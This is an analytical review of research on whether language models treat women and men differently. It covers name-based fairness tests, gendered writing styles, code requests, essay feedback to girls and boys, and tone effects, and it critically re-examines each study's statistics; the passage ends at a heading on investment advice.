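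The finding is slight. The models had to write 120 to 150 words, so one extra "might" raises the rate by 0.7 to 0.8 per 100 words. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also generated only one answer to each version, and the result concerns young men in particular, so gender is hard to separate from age.

The design also limits what the study can show about substance, because every answer had to contain recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan, in about the same number of words. This makes tone easier to compare, but it prevents the model from giving one user a longer or more complete answer. The model could still have left out the reasons behind its advice, but the researchers did not count those.

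### Tests on the models of 2026

OpenAI made name tests part of its standard evaluations after the 2024 study. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the version OpenAI used in March 2026. The user begins with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model replies, and the user then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o grades the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking, or slightly better.

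The test uses more than 600 requests that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias users would normally encounter. The test is an efficient way to check whether a new model repeats GPT-4o mini's mistakes, but it is less suited to finding new ones, because it leaves out requests that GPT-4o mini handled without much bias. Dividing by ten also assumes that the difficult requests are as unrepresentative for the new model as they were for GPT-4o mini.

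OpenAI was still running a first-person fairness evaluation when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The evaluation grades answers for stereotypes, so a good score shows little about whether users named Ashley and Brian get the same explanation of a segmentation fault. To test that, OpenAI could keep the names and the method, replace the fairytales with technical questions, and have the judge check each answer against a list of the causes that a full explanation should include.

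A name may be a weak cue for current models. Van Koevering and Field found no effect from the name a user signed a request with, although the request's writing style did change the answers.

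## What changes when the user's writing style changes

Van Koevering and Field compared two versions of 427 real writing requests, one in a women-associated style and one in a men-associated style. Models responded to the women-associated versions with plainer, less formal text. The differences were small, and the models may have been copying the user's style without inferring anything about gender. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* studied programmers using chatbots and found that women wrote more indirect requests than men but did not get measurably worse code.

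### The same request in two styles

The 427 requests came from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice. For the style associated with women, they told it to add hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and polite forms, and to use "we" and "our" in place of direct demands. For the style associated with men, they asked for direct statements, fewer hedges and adjectives, and more numbers and quantifiers.

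One user wanted help with an email to a professor about a homework grade. In women-associated style, the request became "Could you perhaps guide me on how to write" the email, and the problem became a "slight issue". The men-associated version began "I need to email my professor". These are not quite the same request, because a person who asks for guidance may want advice rather than a finished email. Three raters compared 60 of the rewritten requests with the originals, and a majority judged that 57 still asked for the same thing.

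The rewriting also made the women-associated requests less natural. On a five-point scale of realism, raters gave real requests an average of 4.37, men-associated versions 4.33 and women-associated versions 3.35. The researchers found a hedge in only about 5% of full-sentence requests in WildChat, but the women-associated email requests averaged nine hedges each. Some of the differences in the responses could therefore come from odd or exaggerated writing that few women would produce.

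### Plainer text, but rarely shorter

Van Koevering and Field gave the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and a Llama 3 model (3 billion). They describe the responses to requests written in a style associated with women as shorter, less sophisticated and less formal. The claim about length has the least support, because word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was no longer significant in a second experiment that also varied the name in the sign-off.

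The published average lengths and readability scores come from the second experiment. The table combines the results for women's and men's names.

| Document | Style of request | Words | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Women-associated | 201 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Email | Men-associated | 212 | 51.4 | 9.9 |
| Job application | Women-associated | 284 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Job application | Men-associated | 284 | 30.7 | 13.7 |
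| Resignation letter | Women-associated | 259 | 49.5 | 11.0 |
| Resignation letter | Men-associated | 262 | 47.6 | 11.5 |

The differences in Reading Ease and grade level were statistically significant for emails and job applications but not for resignation letters, of which there were few. Both differences were small, and the one in grade level was less than half a school grade. If Reading Ease varied as much among the job applications as it did among GPT-4's explanations in the study by Joshi and colleagues, the gap of 3.6 points would be a Cohen's d of about 0.25.

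One result went the other way, with GPT-4 using a more varied vocabulary in its emails when the request was in a women-associated style. The researchers treat varied vocabulary as a sign of sophistication, but they measured it by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio tends to be higher in shorter texts, so the result may be weak evidence of more sophisticated writing.

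The formality results support the main claim somewhat better. The formality score rises with nouns and similar words and falls with verbs and pronouns. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for women-associated requests and 63.1 for men-associated ones, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7 respectively. The main text also reports a significant difference for resignation letters, but the detailed results in the appendix show none (p = 0.24). Neither the expression of authority nor politeness differed significantly in any type of document, even though the women-associated requests were 7 to 60 times as polite by the same measure.

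To see whether readers might notice a difference, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters. It usually rated the two writers equally competent. In the remaining pairs, it rated the writer of the men-associated document more competent 25 times and the writer of the women-associated document more competent 11 times. The split was similar for which writer seemed smarter (28 to 13), but closer to even for seniority and power. The researchers treat this as a preliminary check because it covers one model and one judgement per pair.

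The readability gap could also arise simply because some responses include introductory chat before the document. In the paper's opening example, the response to the direct request was a finished email that began with its subject line. The other request began "Let's compose an email together", and the response opened with a few friendly sentences about getting started before the draft. The researchers seem to have scored whole responses, so such an introduction would count as part of the document.

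Even a short introduction could raise a response's Reading Ease score without any change to the letter itself. For example, a 260-word letter with 13 sentences and 468 syllables has a score of 34.3. The score rises to 40.9 if the response opens with these three sentences, which add 23 words and 27 syllables: "I'd be happy to help you with that! Let's start with a simple draft, and we can change it together. Here it is." If women-associated style drew such an introduction in about half of the cases where men-associated style did not, that alone would produce the 3.6-point gap. Scoring only the drafts would show whether introductions explain the gap.

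Even if the drafts themselves were plainer, this would not show that anyone received a less substantive explanation, because an email has to sound like its sender and many people would prefer one that is easier to read. The four models are also small or several years old.

### Tests for mirroring

A model that mirrored its user's style would answer a plainer request in plainer text without treating the user as a woman. Van Koevering and Field tested this explanation in two ways, both with GPT-4. They first used regression to measure how well a property of the request predicted the same property of the response. The resulting R² is the share of the variation in the responses that the prediction accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

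| Property | Emails | Job applications | Resignation letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.065 | 0.188 | 0.331 |
| Average word length | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Number of different words | 0.099 | 0.341 | 0.234 |
| Reading Ease | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.048 |
| Grade level | 0.003 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.105 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| Formality | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.036 |

Because no property of the request explained more than 34% of the variation, the researchers conclude that simple mirroring cannot account for the differences between the two styles. That doesn't follow. Responses vary mostly because the tasks vary: a surgeon's job application will be harder to read than a sailing instructor's, whatever the style of the request. The gap between the styles makes up only a tiny part of the total variation. For two groups of equal size,

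R² = d² / (d² + 4)

so a gap of d = 0.25 accounts for about 1.5% of the variation. A property that explains 25% of it, as Reading Ease does for job applications, could easily produce a gap of that size.

The regression coefficients lead to the same conclusion. For job applications, when a request was one standard deviation easier to read, the response was about 0.5 standard deviations easier. If the women-associated requests were half a standard deviation easier than the men-associated ones, the expected gap between responses would be 0.25 standard deviations, about the size estimated above. The half standard deviation is only an illustration, because the researchers did not publish the difference in readability between the two sets of requests.

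Longer requests drew shorter responses in all three types of document, so mirroring does not explain the length of the responses. In the researchers' printed examples, the women-associated versions of the requests are longer, so the extra words may have contributed to the shorter emails.

The second test was whether the features added to the requests also appeared in the responses and made them plainer. Some did appear. GPT-4's emails averaged 1.5 hedges after women-associated requests and 1.0 after men-associated ones, and its job applications contained about twice as many words such as "we" and "our" (1.25 against 0.64). The features did not carry over into the resignation letters.

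Van Koevering and Field then used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of style into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄)

Each a is the extra amount of one feature in responses to women-associated requests, and each b is how much that feature changes the measure of interest, such as readability. The four features are hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives. If copying these features explained the whole difference between responses, the direct effect would be zero. The researchers found only partial mediation, and only for a few measures. Together, the four features explained 34% of the variation in email length, but less than 1% of the variation in Reading Ease for emails and 7% for job applications.

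This is reasonable evidence that a few extra hedges did not make the responses easier to read. But a model can also copy short sentences, everyday words, contractions or a conversational tone, and the analysis included none of these. To separate mirroring from a reaction to gendered style, the researchers could have fitted

response = α + β × request + γ × style

where "request" and "response" are the same property, such as readability, and γ is the difference that remains between two equally readable requests in different styles. They write that the effects persist after controlling for the complexity of the request, but the regressions they publish have no term for style.

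Other research makes mirroring hard to dismiss. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied conversations from WildChat, the same source as the 427 requests, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For common types of word, such as pronouns and negations, Blevins calculated

P(reply contains the type, given that the message did) − P(reply contains the type)

When a user's message contained a personal pronoun, ChatGPT's reply was 8.6 percentage points more likely than usual to contain one. The effect was smaller for users replying to ChatGPT, at 4.8 points. Across nine types of word, ChatGPT mirrored users about twice as much as they mirrored it, and the imbalance appeared in all eight languages studied. Pronouns also lower the formality score, so mirroring them could explain some of the difference in formality.

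The evidence is less clear on how mirroring changes as models improve. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen Llama and Gemma models replace one speaker in existing dialogues. Models with post-training generally mirrored the other speaker less than models without it, and larger models mirrored slightly less than smaller ones. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) examined the grammar in some of the same data and found that post-trained models shared more sentence structures with the preceding message. But longer replies have more chances to match, and when Eberstadt controlled for the amount of structure in the reply, post-trained models shared fewer. Whether mirroring increases or decreases as models improve therefore depends on what counts as mirroring, and neither study tested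 a current frontier model.

### Names, probes and steering

To test the effect of names, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary" to each request, using the ten most common women's names and the ten most common men's names from the 1990 US census. The name made no significant difference to any measure of complexity in any type of document and did not change the effect of style.

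The researchers take this to mean that implicit cues matter more than explicit ones. A sign-off may also be a poor cue, because people often draft letters for someone else and a model has little reason to assume the name is the user's. The experiment had 2,068 requests across three types of document, which is too few to detect a difference as small as the one Eloundou and colleagues found for names stored in users' profiles.

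Van Koevering and Field next trained linear probes on the activations of the small Llama model. A probe could tell the two styles apart with an accuracy of 0.988, but women's names from men's with an accuracy of only 0.717. The high accuracy on style is unsurprising, because only one set of requests was full of words such as "maybe". A classifier that only counted words might have done as well, as Garg showed for the dashboard study.

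The lower figure for names may come from the method, because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole text before training the probe. A name is only one word in a 50-word request, while style affects words throughout. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model represents a name's gender weakly.

Both probes were most accurate at layer 5 of the model's 28 layers. The abstract describes names and style as encoded in the same space, which suggests a shared mechanism, but a later section describes the two representations as largely orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. These are very different claims. If the model treated women-associated style as a sign that the user was a woman, the two directions should overlap. One could measure the overlap between the probes' weights, w₁ and w₂, as

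cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. A simpler check would be to train a probe on names and see whether it could also classify style. The researchers report neither, so the shared layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Many properties of a text may be easiest to read at the same layer.

To see which layers influence the output, the researchers used activation patching. They took a women-associated request, replaced the model's activations at one layer with those from the men-associated version, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The change, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), was largest in the early layers, at about 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.4 by layer 22.

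These changes are very large. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a value of 6.5 means words that were likely in one version of the model were typically several hundred times less likely in the other. Patching an early layer comes close to swapping one request for another, and almost any rewording might have a similar effect. Patching in activations from a rewrite that changed as many words but had no gendered style would be a useful comparison. Van Koevering and Field also measured only the next word, so the patching results don't show which layers made whole documents plainer.

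In the most telling result, steering the model moderately towards women-associated style made it hedge, with phrases such as "I'm not sure if" and fragments that resembled tag questions. An equal push the opposite way produced formatting errors and stray place names, and stronger pushes either way reduced the output to repeated words. The probe's direction therefore seems to control whether the model itself writes in a hedging style. Mirroring the user's style would require this kind of control, which involves no judgement about who the user is or how much they know.

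### Women and men asking for code

Code is a useful contrast to letters because researchers can test whether it works. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* first analysed 746 requests from real conversations about programming, written by 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedging modal verbs, such as "could". Their most frequent word pair was "can you", at 1.38 uses per 100 words. Both groups mostly wrote indirect requests. The men were somewhat more direct, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

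The researchers gave 34 of these requests to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Using automated checks of the code's style, complexity and maintainability, they found no difference in quality between women's and men's requests, or between direct and indirect ones. This is the closest test of whether natural variation in style affects technical output, but it covered few requests and did not measure how well the models explained the code.

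In the second study, 59 people used a chatbot of their choice to write a password checker and repair a program that counts hashtags. They heard the first task as an audio recording so that they could not paste the instructions into the chatbot. About 38% of the women's submissions and 43% of the men's passed the tests. With only 97 submissions, the margin of error on that gap is about 20 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Submissions averaged 25.7 lines for women and 25.9 for men.

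When the researchers asked eleven models to review the submissions, the models approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%. The table shows the approval rates by provider.

| Provider of the reviewing models | Women's code approved | Men's code approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI | 76.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek | 65.0% | 54.6% |
| Groq (Llama models) | 52.6% | 36.2% |

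The researchers describe this as a bias towards women, but the instructions they print for the reviewing models include only the code, without the author's name or gender. The models might have recognised something about women's coding style, or the women's code might have been slightly better in ways that the tests missed. The instructions asked for code that was "correct, readable, and maintainable", and on average the women's code was a little less complex and easier to maintain, though neither difference was significant. The models were not very careful reviewers, since they approved most of the submissions although fewer than half passed the tests.

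The gap is also less certain than its p-value of 0.008 suggests, because that calculation treats more than 1,000 reviews as independent when they cover only 97 submissions. The margin of error on the overall gap of 7.7 points would be about 6 points if the eleven models' verdicts on each submission were unrelated, but it could be as large as 19 points if the models all tended to like the same code. The true margin lies somewhere in between.

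The third study used artificial requests for five short programs instead of requests from real people. The researchers wrote a neutral version, a "male-coded" version with an introduction from "Jack", and a "female-coded" version with an introduction from "Sarah". Between 54% and 57% of the programs passed their tests, with no significant difference between versions. However, the female-coded requests led to longer code that scored higher for maintainability but lower on a general check of style and likely errors than code from the other two versions.

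The wording of the requests explains most of this. In the female-coded version, the user asked for "brief code-comments" and described the desired solution with words such as "readable", "well-documented" and "maintainable". In the male-coded version, the user asked for no comments and used words such as "streamlined" and "optimized". A model that added comments for Sarah and wrote compact code for Jack was following instructions. The result is therefore almost no evidence about gender, but it shows how easily a researcher can change the content of a request when trying to change only its style.

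### Whether a style effect is a gender effect

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender and then produce stereotyped text. If so, a woman's name should have a similar effect, because a name is usually better evidence of gender than a hedge. But the sign-off names had no effect, which counts against this explanation unless the model didn't connect the name with the user. A better test would be to add "I'm a man" to a request written in a style associated with women. If the response stayed just as plain, the model would probably be reacting to the style itself.

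Tone also affects models' responses in experiments unrelated to gender. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly when the wording was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), rudeness tended to lower accuracy instead, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that responses to impolite requests were about 14 tokens (words or parts of words) longer. Since GPT-4 made the women-associated requests more polite, politeness alone might account for a slightly shorter email.

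The link between gender and style is weak. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation with 3,502 participants. Women used more tentative language, but the average difference was small (d = 0.23). It was 0.15 for hedges, and 0.09 for tentative language overall in studies outside the laboratory. Typed requests may differ from speech, but they don't seem to reveal gender much better. The team that ran the coding studies trained a model to identify a programmer's gender from the requests. It was right 62% of the time on new data, while always guessing "male" would have been right 58% of the time.

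These figures give a rough idea of how much the style effect could contribute to a gap between women and men. Suppose a model gives the full 3.6-point increase in Reading Ease to everyone who writes more tentatively than the midpoint between the average woman and the average man. With a d of 0.23, about 54.6% of women and 45.4% of men would be above that point. The average gap would be

(0.546 − 0.454) × 3.6 ≈ 0.33 points

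which no reader would notice. A man who hedged in every sentence would get the same plainer text as a woman who did, and a woman who wrote bluntly would not get it at all.

Averages across topics could understate the effect on technical questions, because people hedge more on unfamiliar subjects. In an experiment described in UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares asked nearly 300 students to write emails on different topics. Men were tentative when they explained how to buy make-up, and women were tentative when they explained how to change a flat tyre, especially if they thought they were writing to someone of the other gender. On neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant, women and men were equally tentative. If women also hedge more when they ask about programming, a model that simplifies its answers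 to hesitant users would do so more often for women. Some of those users would want the simpler answer, but others would already know the subject well.

Natural writing would be a better basis for such research than exaggerated rewrites. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people of known gender. It placed each conversation before the same set of questions and compared the answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3. The answers differed between women and men, but in no consistent direction. Llama 3 more often gave women legal answers in their favour, while both models were less likely to tell women they qualified for government benefits.

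Kearney and colleagues could not isolate the effect of writing style because the conversations also differed in topic and some users may have stated their gender. They also limited the models' answers to "yes", "no" or a salary figure, so the models could not give explanations.

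## Praise, criticism and tone in feedback to women and girls

When researchers told four language models that a girl had written a school essay, the models' comments became slightly warmer and included fewer requests for reasons, details and evidence. This looks like a mild form of feedback withholding, similar to the gentler evaluations that some people give women. But the researchers counted words rather than criticisms, and a second study of essay feedback supports only their finding about warmth.

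### The same essay by a girl and by a boy

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models each took the role of an English teacher and commented on excerpts from every essay. The researchers added "The student is female", "The student is male" or neither sentence to the instructions.

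To find out which words changed, they compared each word's odds of appearing in the girls' feedback with its odds in the boys':

δ = ln[(f + a) / (F + A − f − a)] − ln[(m + a) / (M + A − m − a)]

z = δ / √(1/(f + a) + 1/(m + a))

Here f and m are the number of times the word appears in feedback to girls and to boys, and F and M are the total numbers of words. The method adds the same imaginary text, called a prior, to both sides. The word appears a times among the prior's A words, the same proportion as in all the feedback combined. Adding the prior pulls the two sides together, so a few chance appearances do not make a rare word stand out. Dividing the result by its likely random error gives the z-score.

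Suppose the feedback for girls and the feedback for boys each contain 20,000 words, and the prior is the two combined. If "love" appears 100 times for girls and 50 times for boys, z is about 2.4. A word that appears 20 times for girls and 10 times for boys has the same ratio, but its z is only about 1.1. Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. They listed the top 20 in each direction that were significant in more than one model. The table sorts most of these words by their apparent use.

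| Use | More common for girls | More common for boys |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | love, wonderful, appreciate | good, interesting |
| Suggestions | consider, may, instead | try |
| Personal address | I, you, we, our | none |
| Subject of the comment | empathy, responsibility, respectful, feel, opinion | why, explain, specific, detail, example, data, claim |

The last row is the most relevant to explanations. "Why" and "explain" usually prompt the pupil to give a reason, so boys seem to have been pressed slightly harder to justify what they wrote. Girls got more remarks such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that one girl write about how volunteering could benefit "girls like us".

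The paper's abstract lists gender among the attributes tested, but it links excessive praise and withheld criticism only to labels for race, language and disability. The discussion extends this claim to girls on weaker evidence, since some words of praise were more common for girls and others for boys, and nobody counted the criticisms. The results section more cautiously describes the pattern for girls as "emotional connection", which fits the words better. Because each comment came with the excerpt it referred to, a researcher could test directly for feedback withholding by counting the comments that named a specific fault and explained how to fix it.

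A less troubling reading of the list is that the models may have treated girls as better writers who needed less correction. "Try", "good", "explain", "support" and "proofread" were more common for boys and also for pupils whom the researchers labelled low achievers. "Consider" and "tone" were more common for girls and also for high achievers, though "instead" fits the opposite pattern. But when a girl's essay is no better than a boy's, as here, she loses useful criticism whether the model underrates or overrates her writing.

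### How much the label changes

Excluding very common words and words about the essay topic, the 20 words typical of girls' feedback made up 6.1% of the words in feedback with no gender label. The female label raised that share by 0.58 percentage points and the male label lowered it by 0.35. In feedback with 200 words left after these exclusions, a girl would see about two more uses of the typical words than a boy would. Other labels changed the feedback much more. Calling the pupil an English language learner raised the share of words typical of that label by 3.8 points, and calling the pupil Black raised the corresponding share from 1.0% to 2.9%.

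Even the small figure for gender may be too high, because Tan and colleagues chose the words and measured their frequency in the same feedback. Even if gender had no effect, some words would appear more often in one group's feedback by chance, and selecting those words would produce a gap. Requiring a word to stand out in more than one model reduces this problem, but choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half would have been safer.

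The word lists also depended on the essay topic. For gender and race, the lists from the two topics shared only 24% to 38% of their top words, compared with 63% to 72% for labels such as low achievement. Some of the mismatches were near-synonyms, but "empathy" and "responsibility" fit a letter about community service better than an essay about Mars, so the words might be quite different for a lab report or a computer program.

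When Tan and colleagues replaced the stated labels with names such as Emily, Juan and Lakisha, the changes in feedback were smaller, less consistent and often hard to distinguish from noise. Non-male names modestly increased the use of words typical of feedback to unmotivated pupils and to pupils with learning disabilities. These results agree with the small or undetectable effects of names on ChatGPT's answers and on drafted letters.

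The labels also had much larger effects than the pupils' real characteristics, often ten times as large. So a girl who pastes her essay into a chatbot without saying anything about herself will probably get much the same comments as a boy. The label matters more if her school's software passes her records to the model, which Tan and colleagues say may happen when schools connect feedback tools to pupil record systems.

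### Gendered words inside an essay

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* looked for differences in feedback without deciding beforehand which words to count. In one experiment, the researchers used a list of 192 word pairs to swap the gendered words in 600 essays, changing male words to female in 300 and female words to male in the other 300. Gendered words made up 0.84% of the text, or about three words in a 400-word essay. In a second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and varied the description of the author, who was either John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex, the neutral case, from a mixed school.

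The words in the first experiment are very weak evidence of the writer's gender. One pupil asks the reader to imagine a woman who is late for work and could fix her hair in a driverless car. Another uses "she" for the author of an article about Venus. A boy could easily have written either essay. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to essays about women and men more than how they treat girls and boys as writers.

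The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two embeddings, u and v, is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the researchers used a permutation test. They mixed the two sets of feedback together, split them at random into two new groups, measured the average distance again, and repeated this 5,000 times. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The table gives the size of each significant difference as Cohen's d.

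| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | Not significant | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | Not significant | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | Not significant | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | Not significant | Not significant |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | Not significant | Not significant |

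Fewer models responded to the description of the author, but two responded strongly. Some of the change may be trivial, because the embedding changes if a model greets the pupil as Emily or mentions her girls' school, even when the advice is the same. The published method does not mention removing such details. The word swaps have the same problem. After the researchers changed "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls" in one essay, GPT-4o mini praised the pupil's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls.

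The researchers link the difference between the first two columns to evidence that models treat male terms as the default. That explanation doesn't fit this measure well, because both columns compare feedback on a version with male words and a version with female words. The distance between two texts is the same whichever came first, so a general reaction to female words should appear in both columns. The two sets of essays must have differed in some other way, or some swaps produced stranger text than others, as "Seagoing Cowgirls" may have done.

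The researchers also may not have run quite the calculation they describe, which makes the effect sizes hard to interpret. Two rounds of feedback on one essay should be more alike than feedback on two different essays, so shuffling should have raised the average distance considerably. But when the researchers resubmitted unchanged essays to GPT-5 mini, the average was 0.161 both before and after shuffling. Random variation does not seem to explain the significant results for swapped words, because in all six models, changing male words to female ones shifted the distance at least 25 times as much as resubmission did.

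### Whether girls get more controlling advice

The same researchers read feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B more closely and conclude that models give boys feedback that supports their independence and give girls directions. In their examples, GPT-4o mini's feedback to John included a suggestion about what he "could have used", while its feedback to Emily included an instruction to "avoid overly complex sentences". This difference matters because a pupil who is offered an option has to think about whether to take it.

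The counts give this conclusion little support. On the researchers' measure of language that supports independence, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 27.1 for Emily, close to the 28 for John and above the 25.5 for Alex, the neutral pupil. The researchers took the 50 samples per group from clusters of feedback that had already separated by gender, and they chose the most typical excerpts to quote. Both steps would make the differences look larger than they are in ordinary feedback.

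Tan and colleagues' word lists also suggest that, if anything, girls got more tentative suggestions, since the models used "consider" and "may" more with girls and "try" more with boys. Taken together, the studies give no good reason to think that models are generally more controlling with girls.

The two studies agree more on warmth. Both found more "I" and "you" in feedback under female cues, and the embedding study also found more questions and exclamations. The size of the difference varied widely. GPT-4o mini used "I" and similar words 0.16 times per 100 words for Emily and 0.08 times for John, or one extra use in 1,250 words. Llama 3 8B used "you" and "your" 15.8 times per 100 words when the essay contained female words and 8.5 times when it contained male ones. In the excerpts, some of its feedback on essays with male words referred to "the student", as if written for a teacher, while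 feedback on essays with female words was addressed to the pupil. The difference is noticeable, but it doesn't show that either version contained better criticism.

### Choosing how difficult an explanation should be

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same news story at three levels of difficulty and asked which version suited a particular student. GPT-4o chose easier versions for a "female" student than for a "male" one.

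An easier version of a text can contain less explanation as well as simpler words. In the easiest version of a story about a meteor shower, dust from a comet comes near the Earth. In the middle version, the Earth passes through the comet's tail. The hardest version adds that the particles break away from a larger body and enter the atmosphere on parallel courses. A girl who got the easiest version would learn the event's name but little about how it happens.

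However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) generally chose harder texts for female students. They also wrote at a higher reading level for female students when the researchers asked for original explanations of 207 subjects. GPT-4o's own explanations showed no clear pattern. The researchers measured the explanations' difficulty only with readability formulas, so the harder ones may have longer words and sentences without giving more reasons.

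The published scores also hide the size of the gaps. Weissburg and colleagues put the labels into categories, such as sex and gender or income, and rescaled the results within each:

score = (average level for the label − average for the category) / spread within the category

If a category contained only "male" and "female", the scores would be +1 and −1 whether the average levels were 2.01 and 1.99 or 2.9 and 1.1. With more labels, the scores are less constrained, but they still show only how the labels compare with one another. So the finding that sex and gender had some of the lowest bias scores doesn't show that gender gaps were small. The study found similar patterns across news topics and in competition mathematics, so it offers no sign of a gap that appears only in technical subjects.

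The instructions encouraged stereotyping because the model had to estimate the student's abilities from only a label. A real user also supplies a question, which is usually much better evidence of what she already knows. Choosing an easier text also doesn't always mean the model has low expectations, since many of the models chose easier texts than the researchers expected for a student labelled "expert".

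### What tone does to the reader

An answer can explain a lot and still talk down to the reader. Nova (2024) tested how people react to such answers in *Mansplainable AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. Each of 108 participants gave three ambiguous sentences to a chatbot, which rated how positive they were and explained the ratings. One chatbot had no instructions about tone, and another was warm and hedged its claims. A third explained everything as if to a five-year-old, expressed no doubt, and used phrases such as "As someone with a profound background such as myself". For example, when one participant entered "call me a taxi", it explained that taxis can take you to new places.

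Participants found this chatbot more patronising and less respectful than either of the others. Women and men did not differ significantly in how they thought the chatbots felt towards them. But according to the abstract of *Mansplainable AI*, women in particular thought the patronising chatbot believed it knew more than they did, and women gave the chatbot without tone instructions higher ratings for confidence than men did. The second result could matter more in practice, because most people use chatbots without changing their tone. Both results are uncertain, since only about 16 women used each chatbot and participants answered about three dozen rating questions. The patronising chatbot also explained obvious things and left other things out, so its content may have annoyed people as much as its tone.

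In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on the warmer tone that models seem to use with girls. They asked 470 people in the United States to find an embassy on a map. Some got directions from a friendly chatbot and some from a curt one, both based on GPT-4.1, while a third group read instructions one step at a time. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied than users of the curt one (101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133) and found the embassy more often (76% against 62%).

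The friendly style's effects on satisfaction and success did not differ significantly between women and men (p = 0.43 for satisfaction and 0.14 for success). The style multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 for women and 1.4 for men. Only the women's result was significant by itself, but that doesn't establish that women benefit more, which would require a significant difference between the two effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the men's effect to the women's runs from about one sixth to somewhat above one. Derner and colleagues warn against giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one, and would rather let users choose.

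Tone may not explain the difference in success. The friendly chatbot had instructions to repeat the directions patiently if the person was confused and to make sure they understood, while the curt one had instructions not to suggest any clarification. The friendly chatbot therefore probably gave more help as well as more encouragement. The people with written directions did best, and their directions included details that both chatbots gave only when asked, such as which of several churches was the right one. Derner and colleagues suggest that this group did best because talking to a chatbot took extra effort, but the completeness of the written directions could explain the result just as well.

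Satisfaction was a poor guide to success. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than people who chose the wrong building, probably because nobody told either group whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to succeed. A pupil who gets warm comments on an essay may also be unable to tell which faults the model left out.

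## Caution and ambition in advice on money, careers and health

When a model has little information about users except their gender, it tends to recommend slightly safer investments and lower salary targets to women than to men. Researchers have found this in models from several companies, including some released in 2026. They have rarely checked whether women also get fewer reasons for the advice, and the little evidence available shows no clear gap.

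Cautious advice can be substantive. Suppose two people ask how to invest savings that they won't need for 25 years. One answer recommends putting 60% in shares. It explains that share prices can fall by half in a crash, that they usually have time to recover over 25 years, and that keeping the other 40% out of shares should stop a nervous investor from selling at the bottom. Another answer recommends putting 90% in shares because shares do well in the long run. The first answer is more cautious and also explains more. Advice can differ in what it recommends, how much reasoning supports it, and how many warnings come with it, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the others.

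### Investment advice

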